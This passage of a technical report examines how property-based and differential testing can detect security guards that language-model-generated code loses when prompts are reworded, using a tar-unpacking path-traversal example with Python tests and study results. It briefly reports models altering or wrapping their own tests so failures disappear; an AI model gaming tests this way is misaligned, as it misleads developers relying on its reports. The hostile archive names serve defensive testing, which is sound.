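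The conditions can also come from the task instead of the program's behaviour. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), conditions that language models wrote from natural-language descriptions caught about one in eight real bugs in Defects4J, including some that Daikon missed. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes a way to combine the two sources, in which a model writes conditions from the code, its documentation and Daikon's suggestions. If the condition about the destination folder comes from the task, the archive that writes into uploads-old exposes a bug in the baseline program, and the developer can fix the guard and keep the condition.

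## Property-based tests written by language models

In a property-based test, a program generates many inputs and checks a stated condition on each one. For the unpacking functions, such a test could supply the hostile archives that invariant inference lacks. Language models can now write these tests, including the condition to check. However, if a model's code fails to guard against a threat, the test it writes may leave out the same threat.

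### The parts of a test

The technique comes from QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000. Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe a property-based test as an approximation of the claim

for every x in X: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x)).

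Here X is the set of possible inputs, f is the program, and P is the property. The precondition pre(x) holds when x is an input the program has to handle. A generator draws inputs that meet the precondition, and an oracle checks the property on each input and its output. The Hypothesis library tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, the library shrinks it by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. The developer then sees a small counterexample instead of a large random one.

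The precondition in a security test can wrongly exclude the inputs an attacker would use. A test of a sorting function can reasonably ignore lists that mix numbers with text, because no sensible caller would supply them. But an attacker chooses what goes into an uploaded archive, so the unpacking function has to handle archives that no honest user would make. If the test writer excludes "../config.py" as an invalid name, the test won't check whether the function handles that attack.

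### A test for the unpacking functions

The following test checks that unpacking an archive changes nothing outside the destination folder.

```python
import tarfile, tempfile
from pathlib import Path
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

name = st.tuples(
    st.sampled_from(["", "../", "../../"]),
    st.sampled_from(["", "photos/", "uploads-old/"]),
).map(lambda parts: "".join(parts) + "f.txt")

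def outside(top, dest):
    return {p: p.read_bytes() for p in top.rglob("*")
            if p.is_file() and not p.is_relative_to(dest)}

@given(st.lists(name, min_size=1, max_size=3))
def test_stays_inside(names):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as temp:
        top = Path(temp)
        dest = top / "srv/app/uploads"
        dest.mkdir(parents=True)
        archive = top / "test.tar"
        with tarfile.open(archive, "w") as tar:
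            for n in names:
                tar.addfile(tarfile.TarInfo(n))
        before = outside(top, dest)
        unpack(archive, dest)
        assert outside(top, dest) == before
```

The generator is the definition of `name`, together with the line that starts with `@given`. Each name goes up zero, one or two folders, may enter another folder, and ends in `f.txt`. The test puts one to three such files in an archive, records every file outside the destination, and unpacks the archive. The last line is the oracle, which checks for changes outside the destination.

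On Python 3.13 or earlier, the variant program fails almost immediately, because two-thirds of the names lead outside the destination. Hypothesis should shrink the failure to an archive containing only "../f.txt", which makes the cause obvious. The variant program also doesn't create a missing folder, but this doesn't cause a false alarm because the test creates the folder first.

The baseline program also fails the test, because its commonprefix guard lets "../uploads-old/f.txt" through. The test catches this because it uses is_relative_to, which compares whole folder names. A developer who assumed the baseline program was secure would learn about the flaw before comparing the program with anything else.

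The generator finds this flaw only because it can produce a neighbouring folder whose name begins with "uploads". If it produced only names such as "../photos/f.txt", the baseline program would pass every time. Too many hostile files in one archive can also hide the flaw, because the guard rejects the whole archive if any file fails its check. One in nine single-file archives from this generator reveals the flaw, but only about one in twenty archives with three files does. Even at the lower rate, 100 archives would almost certainly include at least one that reveals it.

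The faulty guard has remained in security-conscious projects for years. According to Larson, a 2013 audit found a path traversal flaw caused by commonprefix in SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from whistleblowers. An advisory on Corgea's website describes the same guard in the download manager pyLoad, where the function for unpacking tar archives kept the broken comparison although another function used the correct one. The security company CodeAnt AI found the flaw in the archive tool patool, which accepted a folder whose name was the destination's name followed by "-evil". In each case, a generator that appends a few characters to the destination's name could have produced the attack.

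### How many generated archives have to be hostile

If a fraction p of the generated archives would reveal the missing guard, and the test draws archives independently, the chance that at least one of n archives reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Fraction of archives that reveal the flaw | Detected with 100 archives | Detected with 1,000 archives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
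| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Hypothesis avoids repeating inputs, so its draws aren't quite independent, but the formula is a good guide when there are many possible archives. If a generator built names from random characters, with 100 equally likely choices for each character, only one name in a million would start with "../", and a test with 100 archives would catch the missing guard about 0.01% of the time. Names that start with "/" would be more common, but the test would miss those files because they would land outside the temporary folder it checks, if the operating system allowed the program to write them at all.

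The first row of the table matters most because running the test for longer doesn't help. The test above has this blind spot. A tar archive can contain a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location. Suppose the first member is a link called "photos" that points to "..", and the second is a file called "photos/f.txt". The baseline program's guard computes a path inside the destination for the file, because abspath reads only the path's text and doesn't follow links. On Python 3.13 or earlier, extractall creates the link and then writes the file through it into the folder above the destination. The generator never produces links, so p is zero and the test can't reveal this second flaw.

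To include the attack, a test must generate a link followed by a file whose path passes through it, so adding another name to a list isn't enough. Naziri and colleagues call this kind of requirement a relational constraint. Hypothesis's built-in generators draw each value separately, so the test usually needs a custom generator that builds the link and the file together.

Models often write generators that can't produce the inputs needed to trigger a bug. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked nine models to write Hypothesis tests from the libraries' documentation. Each test drew 200 inputs. The models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. In a sample of the failures, 31% came from tests that explicitly discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% came from generators whose range of values didn't include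 those inputs. When the developers of Hypothesis wrote a test-writing command for the coding agent Claude Code, they noticed that models similarly added unnecessary limits, such as a maximum list length. Explicit instructions against this didn't fully solve the problem.

Jing and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult by dropping or redesigning problems if two reference models each found every bug on the first attempt. Every remaining bug also violated a documented rule, whereas the request for an unpacking function may not mention that files must stay inside the destination folder. The detection rates therefore don't carry over directly to missing guards.

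The wording of the request also affects how many bugs the model finds. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a failing test, it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%, because it usually stopped after the first. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification raised the share of bugs it found from 39% to 81%. A developer who wants a security test should therefore ask for tests that cover all the properties that matter, rather than for one test that fails.

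### Python versions that hide the missing guard

On Python 3.14 or later, both unpacking functions would pass the test, because extractall's default filter raises an error, which the functions catch before returning False. The filter also rejects "../uploads-old/f.txt", so the baseline program's flaw disappears.

Checking the version number isn't always enough to know which behaviour to expect. According to the Python documentation, filters arrived in 3.12, but some older versions may have received them in security updates. The documentation also describes a setting that restores the older default of trusting every archive, which makes the test depend on the program's own guard:

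```python
tarfile.TarFile.extraction_filter = staticmethod(
    tarfile.fully_trusted_filter)
```

The setting applies only when a program doesn't specify a filter. A variant that calls extractall with filter="data" would still pass the test, as it should, while one that relies on the default would fail.

The test should trust the archive when the developer wants to know whether a rewording removed the guard from the code. It should use a particular server's Python version and settings when the developer wants to know whether the program is dangerous on that server. Code flagged under the trusting default isn't necessarily vulnerable on Python 3.14, but it would become unsafe if copied to an older system.

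### Results on established software

Most of the evidence on tests written by models comes from existing software rather than newly generated code. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to read a Python module, propose properties, write Hypothesis tests, run them, and report failures it judged to be real bugs. They ran the prompt, called Agentic-PBT in later work, on 933 modules from 100 popular packages, which produced 984 bug reports.

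Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They considered 16 of them worth reporting to the maintainers. One bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that draws from a distribution of positive numbers sometimes returned negative ones. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

The model cost $5.56 per report, which Maaz and colleagues calculate as $9.93 per real bug. However, they drew their sample from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest. If the other 20% contained no real bugs, the cost would be about $12.40 per real bug. Both figures leave out the cost of checking the reports. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later round in which three experts reviewed the most serious reports,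 taking an average of one hour per bug. At any professional wage, an hour of review costs far more than the model does.

The reviews were slow partly because it is hard to know what a program should do. At first, the two people who judged the 50 reports agreed only slightly more often than chance. One false alarm came from a test that required a function for calculating Easter to always return a Sunday. The function can calculate Easter using the Julian calendar but return the result as a date in the modern calendar, and the test was based on a misunderstanding of how the two fit together. The rule that unpacking must not change files outside the destination is much clearer, so a failure should take less time to check.

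Naziri and colleagues applied Agentic-PBT to ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler GCC and the remote-login software OpenSSH. Using Claude Opus 5, they filed 180 bugs. Other people had independently reported 44 of these, but too late for the reports to be in the model's training data. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, including at least one in every program, and rejected 3. The other 68 were awaiting a response. Only 24 of the 180 bugs involved a crash, an uncaught error or a program that stopped responding. The rest were wrong results, which a test can find only if it specifies what the right result would be.

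The low rejection rate covers only failures that were screened before they were filed. A model first discarded failures it considered false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced the rest. In a separate sample of 30 unscreened failures, only 9 were real problems. A developer who automatically rejects every program that fails a model-written test should expect many false alarms unless someone has checked the test first.

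Naziri and colleagues also found that tests were weaker when a program revealed little about what it was doing, which they call low observability. For example, the job scheduler cronie reads a file in which some lines define settings and others define jobs, but its output doesn't show how it interpreted each line. The model got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. Its test wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so an error meant that cronie had treated the line as another setting.

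The unpacking functions have the same problem. The function `outside` solves it by checking the disk, much like the wrapper used for inferring invariants. Other security properties are harder to observe. For example, the output of a weak random number generator can look as random as that of a secure one, so a scanner rule is still the better check for that weakness.

### Results on generated programs

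In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues tested newly generated code with a method called X-PBT. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 solved small programming problems from two sets, MBPP+ and HumanEval, and models also wrote the property-based tests. Of the programs that passed the usual unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a generated property, depending on the model and the problem set. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a hidden set of tests still failed a property.

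These rates include any failures caused by mistakes in the tests, so they aren't rates of faulty programs. But disagreements with the accepted answer weren't always false alarms, since 26% of the failures that the researchers checked by hand exposed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. The test of the unpacking functions also exposes a flaw in the program used as the baseline, its faulty guard. A developer who assumed the baseline was right and adjusted the test until it passed would have left that flaw in place.

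The problems in MBPP+ and HumanEval rarely involve an attacker, so X-PBT doesn't measure how often a generated test catches a missing security check. A model also has to turn each requirement into a property before testing it. In *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), two older models missed 9% to 13% of the constraints at this step on similar problems. Security requirements that the prompt never mentions are probably easier to miss.

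### A threat missing from both the code and the test

Agentic-PBT's prompt instructs the model to test only properties that are explicit in the code's documentation, comments or use elsewhere. This reduces false alarms, but it could also cause the model to miss the security property here. Nothing in the variant program specifies where files may go, so a model that follows the instruction might test that the function returns False when the folder is missing, and ignore path traversal entirely. The guard in the baseline program is a much better clue to the property, and a tool like Oca could also use it to recover the property from the code.

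The prompt's rules for reviewing failures create a second risk. When a test fails, the model checks whether the program's callers would supply such an input. For a function that receives archives only from the developer's own backup system, a name containing "../" could reasonably count as a false alarm. For a function that receives uploads, the same decision would hide a vulnerability. Naziri and colleagues found a harmless example of this in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The model reported a failure but then changed its final test so that it no longer generated the input that caused it. Developers should therefore read the model's reports as well as run its final tests.

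Having one model write the code and another write the tests may be safer, since two models may have different blind spots, but the benefit is unclear. Maaz and colleagues describe a 2025 system that has separate models write the code and the property-based tests, then uses test failures to guide repairs to the code. Holloway and colleagues swapped the models that wrote the tests and found that the failure rates were not caused by models favouring their own code.

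Jing and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a second prompt can help more than a second model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for property-based tests, reliably found 317 of the 365 planted bugs (in at least two of three runs). Adding its tests from a more open-ended prompt brought the total to 347, and tests from all the other models and prompts added only 16 more. However, the researchers added whichever set of tests contributed most at each step, so bugs found by both Sonnet's second prompt and another model counted only towards Sonnet. Different models were also better at some of the hardest problems, which is a reason to use more than one.

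Neither study shows whether a model's tests miss the same security requirements as its code. The models in Jing and colleagues' experiment hadn't written the libraries they tested. Holloway and colleagues did test generated code, but on problems with few security requirements. A direct experiment would collect generated programs that lack a guard, ask the model that wrote them and a different one for tests, and count how often each test produces the relevant attack. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for reworded prompts.

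A model may also omit a security check that it can write once the threat is explained. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) describes a case where a model's first program for unpacking a tar archive called extractall with no guard. Given an explanation of path traversal, the model added a check that stopped the extraction if a file would land outside the folder. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests a simple precaution. Before asking for a test, the developer can ask the model what an attacker could put into each input, or name the type of weakness. A different model given only the original request may make the same omission.

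### One test for every wording

Language models have quickly become better at writing tests. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), the best model, GPT-4, wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties researchers could extract from documentation. Today a developer could ask for a new test with every variant program. For each program feature that Naziri and colleagues tested, Agentic-PBT cost about $2.20 with Claude Opus 5 and about four cents with GLM-5.3-Flash.

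The main problem with writing new tests is that they can change with the prompt too. If mentioning a particular customer makes a model write less secure code, it could also weaken the test, and the variant program would pass. Even harmless rewording may have some effect. Qwen 3.6 Plus found between 71% and 76% of the bugs when Jing and colleagues gave it three versions of the same instructions, although some of that spread may be chance. With a fixed test, a difference between two results has to come from the programs or the random choice of inputs, and using the same random seed for every program removes most of the variation from inputs.

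A fixed test also makes human review practical. Suppose a model omits the relevant attack from one test in ten. If each of 20 variant programs gets a new test, about two of the tests will be unable to detect a missing guard, and a reviewer must read all 20 to find them. A single shared test has a 10% chance of being useless for every program, which is worse if nobody reviews it. But one person can review it in a few minutes and then use it on all 20 programs and any later ones.

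Besides reading a test, a developer can check it by running it on one program that should fail and one that should pass, as CWEval does with its reference programs. This can catch mistakes like one Maaz and colleagues describe, in which a test passed only because the model had wrapped all of it in code that suppressed errors. Once the model removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug. For the unpacking task, the variant program can serve as the unsafe program, and adding filter="data" to its extractall call gives a suitable safe one.

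The developer should also check that a program that does nothing can't pass the test. A second property can require that every file from an archive with only harmless names appears in the right place, with the right contents. The two properties should use separate generators, because a secure program may refuse a whole archive if just one member is hostile.

A developer can reuse the test only if every variant program has a function with the same name and arguments, which the developer can specify in all versions of the prompt. Testing 100 small archives should then take no more than a few seconds per program, with no further model calls.

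A failed test means that a program is unsafe, but the baseline program may have the same flaw. Running each counterexample from Hypothesis on the baseline too shows whether both programs share the flaw or the tested program has lost a security property.

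## Differential testing of programs written from different prompts

A property-based test needs someone to state the property. Differential testing instead compares the program with a second one and flags any input on which they behave differently. For a prompt variation, the obvious second program is the baseline, so nobody has to specify beforehand that files must stay inside the destination folder. The drawbacks are that many differences have nothing to do with security and that a flaw shared by both programs produces no difference.

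### Comparing programs without a specification

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the method after several years of its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. Working out by hand what a randomly generated C program should print takes far too long, so the team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one result differed, or a compiler crashed or ran forever, the team had a possible bug. Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, but the method also exposed many in Digital's own.

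Random characters made poor inputs because they rarely got past the compiler's first stage, which splits text into words and symbols. To test the later stages, the generator had to produce C programs that compiled, ran and printed enough of their internal values for a difference to show. Randomly altered archives have the same problem. A tar archive stores a checksum for each member's header, which includes the member's name, so changing a random byte in a name usually makes the archive invalid. Both unpacking functions would then return False, and the guard would go untested.

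A program's inputs also include its settings and environment. The first time Digital's team varied the compiler options, they found a compiler that couldn't compile its own header files. For the unpacking functions, the environment includes the Python version and whether the destination folder exists.

Some differences between compilers are legitimate, because the C standard leaves certain operations undefined. When a generated program produced a difference, the team reran it with checks on its arithmetic and discarded it if it had broken the standard's rules. They then automatically shortened the remaining programs, often from more than 500 lines to a few, by repeatedly deleting or simplifying parts and checking that the difference remained. This could take 10,000 compilations, but it saved a person from reading the long version.

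McKeeman also proposed comparing an old compiler with its replacement, which is similar to comparing a baseline program with a variant. The comparison flags every change from the old behaviour, including improvements. A written standard can help decide which changes matter in a compiler, but a one-sentence request for an unpacking function leaves much more of the behaviour unspecified.

### Missing permission checks in the Java library

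*A Security Policy Oracle* (Srivastava, Bond and colleagues, 2011), a well-known security application of this idea, compared three implementations of Java's standard library (Sun's JDK, GNU Classpath and Apache Harmony) without running them. Java programs could load untrusted code, so the library had to check that code's permissions before letting it do things such as open a network connection.

For every function that outside code could call, the analysis listed which of 31 permission-checking methods came before each sensitive event. The sensitive events were calls to non-Java code, through which Java reaches files and networks, and returns of results to the caller. The analysis also recorded whether each check occurred on every path to the event or only on some. It then compared the lists for functions that two libraries had in common, at least 4,100 for each pair.

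The comparison found 20 vulnerabilities, 11 bugs that made the libraries incompatible, and 3 false alarms. Most of the real problems were in functions where one library had checks and another had none, as with the two unpacking functions. In another case, Harmony's function for connecting a datagram socket (used to send individual network messages) omitted one of the checks in the JDK's version. The JDK used its full combination of checks nowhere else, so a tool that learns common patterns from one library would probably have missed the flaw and might have flagged the correct version as unusual.

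The method works well for Java because the 31 checks have fixed names. The guard in the baseline unpacking function, however, is a few lines of ordinary path handling, and an equally secure program could use commonpath, is_relative_to or the filter in Python's tarfile module. An analysis would have to recognise all of these as the same check. The method therefore suits generated code whose checks go through a few standard functions, such as a web framework's login check. Even there it can miss a guard that checks the wrong value, because Srivastava and colleagues didn't compare the arguments passed to each check.

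They also argued that every real difference between the three libraries was a problem, since all three had to follow the same interface. Programs written from a short request don't have to follow a common interface, so differences between them can be harmless.

### How often rewritten programs change their behaviour

Language models often change what a program does even when told not to. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) gave six models 364 working Python programs and asked for a faster version and a simpler version of each. They told the models to return the original if they couldn't change it safely. This produced 4,368 refactorings, which are rewrites meant to preserve behaviour.

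A fuzzer, a tool that generates many varied inputs, then supplied 2,000 for each short function and 1,000 for each longer program. A refactoring failed if its output differed from the original's on any input. After excluding 830 refactorings that timed out or didn't compile, Dristi and Dwyer found that the share that changed the program's behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Behaviour changed in around 26% of refactorings, whether the prompt asked for simpler or faster code.

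The tests that came with the programs missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or about 22%. If every equivalent refactoring passed those tests, about 7% of the refactorings that passed had changed the program's behaviour. Having more tests didn't obviously help. The tests missed 22% of the faulty refactorings both in the set with about 21 tests per program and in the set with three, although the programs in the two sets also differed in difficulty.

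These rates don't carry over directly to prompt variations. A model refactoring code sees the program whose behaviour it should preserve, while a model answering a reworded request sees only the request. It therefore has more freedom to make different choices, and harmless differences are probably more common. The fuzzer also followed constraints on valid inputs, which GPT-4 proposed and people checked, but an attacker wouldn't keep to them. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026.

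### Running the two unpacking functions side by side

A differential test of the unpacking functions has to compare the files each program writes as well as its return value. The next table shows the results on Python 3.13 or earlier. The damaged archive contains a complete file called "../config.py" followed by a truncated file.

| Input | Return values (baseline, variant) | Files written by the baseline | Files written by the variant |
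|---|---|---|---|
| "../config.py" | False, True | None | config.py, outside the destination |
| Damaged archive | False, False | None | config.py, and an incomplete second file |
| Ordinary archive, folder missing | True, False | All files, in a new folder | None |
| "../uploads-old/a.txt" | True, True | a.txt, outside the destination | a.txt, outside the destination |

Comparing only return values would flag the simple attack but miss the one in the damaged archive. In that attack, the variant program overwrites config.py, then hits an error and returns False, the same value the baseline program returns when it refuses an archive. Comparing the files as well reveals the overwrite.

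The missing folder causes a false alarm, and the comparison does not rank it as less serious than the overwritten config.py. The comparison also misses the unsafe behaviour with uploads-old, because the commonprefix flaw gives the baseline program the same behaviour as the variant.

Each program also needs a fresh copy of the file system for every input. If the baseline program runs first and creates the missing folder, the folder will already exist when the variant program runs, and the variant will unpack the archive normally. In the uploads-old case, a file left over from the first program could make it look as if the second changed nothing.

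### Finding an archive that separates the programs

A differential test can reuse the generator from the property-based test, unchanged, to produce hostile archives. If there is no such generator, a tool can examine the two programs to look for inputs on which they behave differently.

Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps inputs that make a program execute new lines of code, then alters those inputs to reach more lines. Whether the fuzzer finds a missing guard can depend on which program it fuzzes. In the baseline program, only a hostile archive reaches the "return False" inside the loop, so a fuzzer must generate one to cover every line. The variant program lacks that line, so ordinary archives, a damaged one and a missing folder are enough to run all its code.

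*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* generates programs from 18 rewordings of a prompt and fuzzes the program from the original prompt for one minute. Fuzzing the original program suits the search for a guard that a variant has lost, though a fuzzer that alters raw bytes would have trouble with tar's checksums. It would be less suitable for finding dangerous code that appears only in the variant.

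*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to write tests for a code change, then measures how many of the changed lines the tests run in the old and new versions combined, so a deleted guard counts as code that needs a test. On 463 proposed changes to open-source Python projects, the tests ran an average of 91% of the changed lines and exposed a difference in behaviour for 78% of the changes. Many of those differences were intentional, since developers usually change code to change what it does.

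A model can also read both programs and look for an input on which they behave differently. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) had Gemini Flash 2.0 write inputs, see the resulting outputs and try again, using at most 21 model calls per program. The study compared about 10,000 generated solutions with reference programs. The method reported an important difference in 24% of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's unit tests.

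For the unpacking functions, the baseline program's guard would again be a strong clue, but a model that compares only return values could miss the damaged archive. Allamanis and Yin point out that their method can overlook side effects, such as written files, unless the test records them.

### Keeping only the security losses

Some differences are noise, which a tool can remove with modest extra computation. Hu and colleagues remove incidental details such as timestamps, then rerun every test on both versions and discard any test whose result changes on either one. Rerunning the tests roughly doubles the running time. For the unpacking functions, the comparison should ignore when each program created a file but still check where it created the file.

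How to compare errors is less obvious. Hu and colleagues treat two errors as different if their types differ, while Allamanis and Yin treat all errors as equal. Treating all errors as equal avoids false alarms when two secure programs refuse an archive with different errors. But if one program refused an archive and the other raised an error halfway through the attack, the test would miss the security loss unless it also compared the files.

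Discarding invalid inputs is a more dangerous way to reduce false alarms, because it could exclude "../config.py", just as a badly chosen precondition could in a property-based test. Allamanis and Yin also use Gemini Flash 2.0 to judge whether each difference matters, and its instructions allow it to dismiss differences on inputs that break the task's unstated assumptions. The model receives the task, the input and the two outputs. For the hostile archive, the outputs would be False from one program and True from the other, with nothing to show that config.py had changed, so the model could reasonably dismiss the difference as two ways of handling a strange name.

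This filter removes many false alarms. Without it, the method would have reported a difference in 43% of the solutions that passed the unit tests, instead of 24%. When Allamanis and Yin reviewed a sample of the differences the filter kept, they agreed that 77% were important. They didn't measure how many important differences the filter discarded, which matters more to a developer looking for security losses.

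The developer can instead filter by effect. The function below takes the set of paths each program changed and returns the files outside the destination that only the variant program wrote.

```python
def lost_containment(baseline_files, variant_files, dest):
    outside = {p for p in variant_files
               if not p.is_relative_to(dest)}
    return outside - baseline_files
```

This filter drops the missing-folder difference and keeps both attacks on config.py. To write it, the developer must know that files have to stay inside the destination, so the method loses its main advantage. The filter also misses every other kind of loss, such as an archive that fills the disk. Without the final subtraction, it would be the same as the property-based test's oracle and would also catch the uploads-old flaw.

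A broader filter could cover several common properties, for example by keeping any difference in files outside the working folder, network connections or commands run. The same recording setup would serve many tasks. Such a filter would still miss effects that stay within the program, such as a weaker password hash, and would sometimes flag harmless temporary files.

Adding details to the request can also prevent harmless differences. If the original prompt and every variation specify that the function should create a missing folder and return False on failure, the programs are less likely to differ in those behaviors. But the results then apply to the more detailed prompts, and a model might include a guard at a different rate when the request is vaguer.

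A person can review the flagged inputs that remain. One harmless cause may produce thousands of them, so it helps to group them by how the programs differ and show the reviewer the shortest input from each group. The reviewer would need to make only a few decisions for the unpacking functions, but each new variant program can differ in new ways.

### When both programs have the same flaw

Comparison works best when programs fail on different inputs. Engineers once hoped to guarantee this by having separate teams write versions of the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, a vote among the versions' outputs decides each result. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals indicate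 a threat. The researchers ran every version on one million inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Each version was reliable on its own, and six never failed, but some inputs made eight versions fail at once. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that this happened on 1,255. The same article describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors, which wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. If failures had been independent, there would have been 6, 57 and 6 joint failures in the three languages, but they observed 426, 424 and 424.

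Knight and Leveson also criticised testing two versions against each other and accepting any output on which they agreed. Differential testing does the same, so it passes when both versions make the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured shared failures on a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three prompt styles and five samples per combination. Of the roughly 200,000 programs, 59% passed three basic tests and entered the main analysis.

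Suppose programs i and j fail F_i and F_j of the T tests for a problem. If their failures are unrelated, the expected number of tests that both fail is

E = F_i × F_j / T.

The researchers compare this with the observed number O by computing

Z = (O − E) / √Var, where Var = F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T² (T − 1)).

For example, suppose one program fails 4 of 20 tests and the other fails 5. By chance, they would share an average of 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure. If they share 3, the variance is about 0.63 and Z is about 2.5. Unrelated programs would share at least 3 failures only about 3% of the time. The formula accounts for how many tests each program fails, so two weak programs don't get a high score just for failing often.

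On ordinary inputs, the average Z was 2.04, and 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the average rose to 3.39, but the share of significant pairs rose only slightly, to 72%. Part of the rise in Z comes from the larger number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests have a Z of √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. This is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the average of 21 edge cases.

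The formula also assumes that all tests are equally difficult. If one test is much harder than the rest, two programs may both fail it because of different mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues separated edge cases from ordinary inputs to reduce this problem, but tests within each group can still differ in difficulty.

### How much extra versions help

The researchers next combined programs by majority vote, counting a group as reliable on a problem if most of its members passed each test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The researchers also calculated how much the groups would have gained if their members had failed independently. The table shows what fraction of that gain the groups achieved.

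| Programs in the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped much more than using different prompts. Even a prompt style that asked for an unconventional solution hardly changed which tests the programs failed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded that minor differences in human programmers' working environments would do little to prevent shared failures. Some pairs of models did better than average, such as GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose groups of five programs achieved 0.69 of the possible gain.

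Programs that fail in different ways can also share a cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most failed because they relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

These results concern functional faults in contest problems, not missing security checks. Differential testing can still flag two programs that fail the same test if their wrong answers differ. Missing guards are harder to detect this way, because two unpacking functions without a guard write the same file to the same place, so their wrong behaviour is identical.

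Shared omissions may also be common. All seven distinct programs that Pearce and colleagues obtained from Copilot for the archive task were vulnerable, so any comparison among them could have missed the flaw. Suppose a model includes a guard in half of its programs. If its choices under two prompts are unrelated, both programs lack the guard in 25% of pairs. If the correlation between the choices is 0.6, both lack it in 40% of pairs and both have it in another 40%. The test then finds no difference in guards in 80% of pairs, and half of those pairs are unsafe.

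Choosing among generated programs by vote can make security worse. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes a method that generates many programs, groups those that produce identical outputs, and returns one from the largest group if it is large enough. On a set of programming problems, this cut the share of wrong answers from about 65% to 2%, though the method declined to answer when agreement was low. The remaining errors came from shared misreadings of the prompt. The method assumes that correct programs agree and incorrect ones differ from one another, but programs that omit the same security check also agree.

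If each of five programs independently has a 40% chance of including the guard, a majority will have it only 32% of the time, so voting is worse than picking one program at random. However, the five programs will disagree on a hostile archive 91% of the time. A developer should therefore investigate any disagreement, even when only one program refuses an archive that the other four accept.

### Using one model with two prompts

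Rewording the prompt for one model is a poor way to obtain independent programs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* reports that even for choosing a correct solution, sampling one prompt 18 times worked slightly better than using 18 rewordings. The advantage averaged 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points in three runs with three models.

But a developer checking whether a rewording removed a guard doesn't need independent programs. It is better to keep the model and its settings the same, so that the wording is the only deliberate change. Programs from one model also tend to look alike, which should reduce harmless differences. Nogueira and colleagues found that C++ programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. A flaw that appears under both wordings raises no alarm, which is correct for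 this purpose because the rewording didn't cause it.

Pairs of programs from the unchanged prompt again serve as the control. If the two programs in these pairs behave differently on hostile archives as often as baseline programs and variants do, there is no evidence that the wording matters.

Finding flaws that both generated programs share requires comparing them with a program from another source. For the archive task, a third function could call extractall with filter="data", which uses a guard that Python's developers maintain. Both generated programs would then behave differently from the third on the archive with "../uploads-old/a.txt". The third function would also introduce some harmless differences. For example, given a member named "/notes.txt", Python's filter removes the leading slash and puts the file inside the destination, while the baseline program refuses the whole archive.

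## Choosing which prompt variations to test

Even a perfect test of generated code finds nothing if nobody tries the wording that makes the model leave out a guard. Suppose a fraction q of the possible wordings leads to an unsafe program, and the test catches an unsafe program with probability d. If a developer picks m wordings at random and generates one program from each, the chance of finding at least one loss is

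1 − (1 − qd)ᵐ.

With q = 1%, 20 wordings and a test that catches 80% of unsafe programs, the chance of catching at least one unsafe program is about 15%. A perfect test would raise it only to 18%, while trying 100 wordings with the imperfect test would raise it to 55%.

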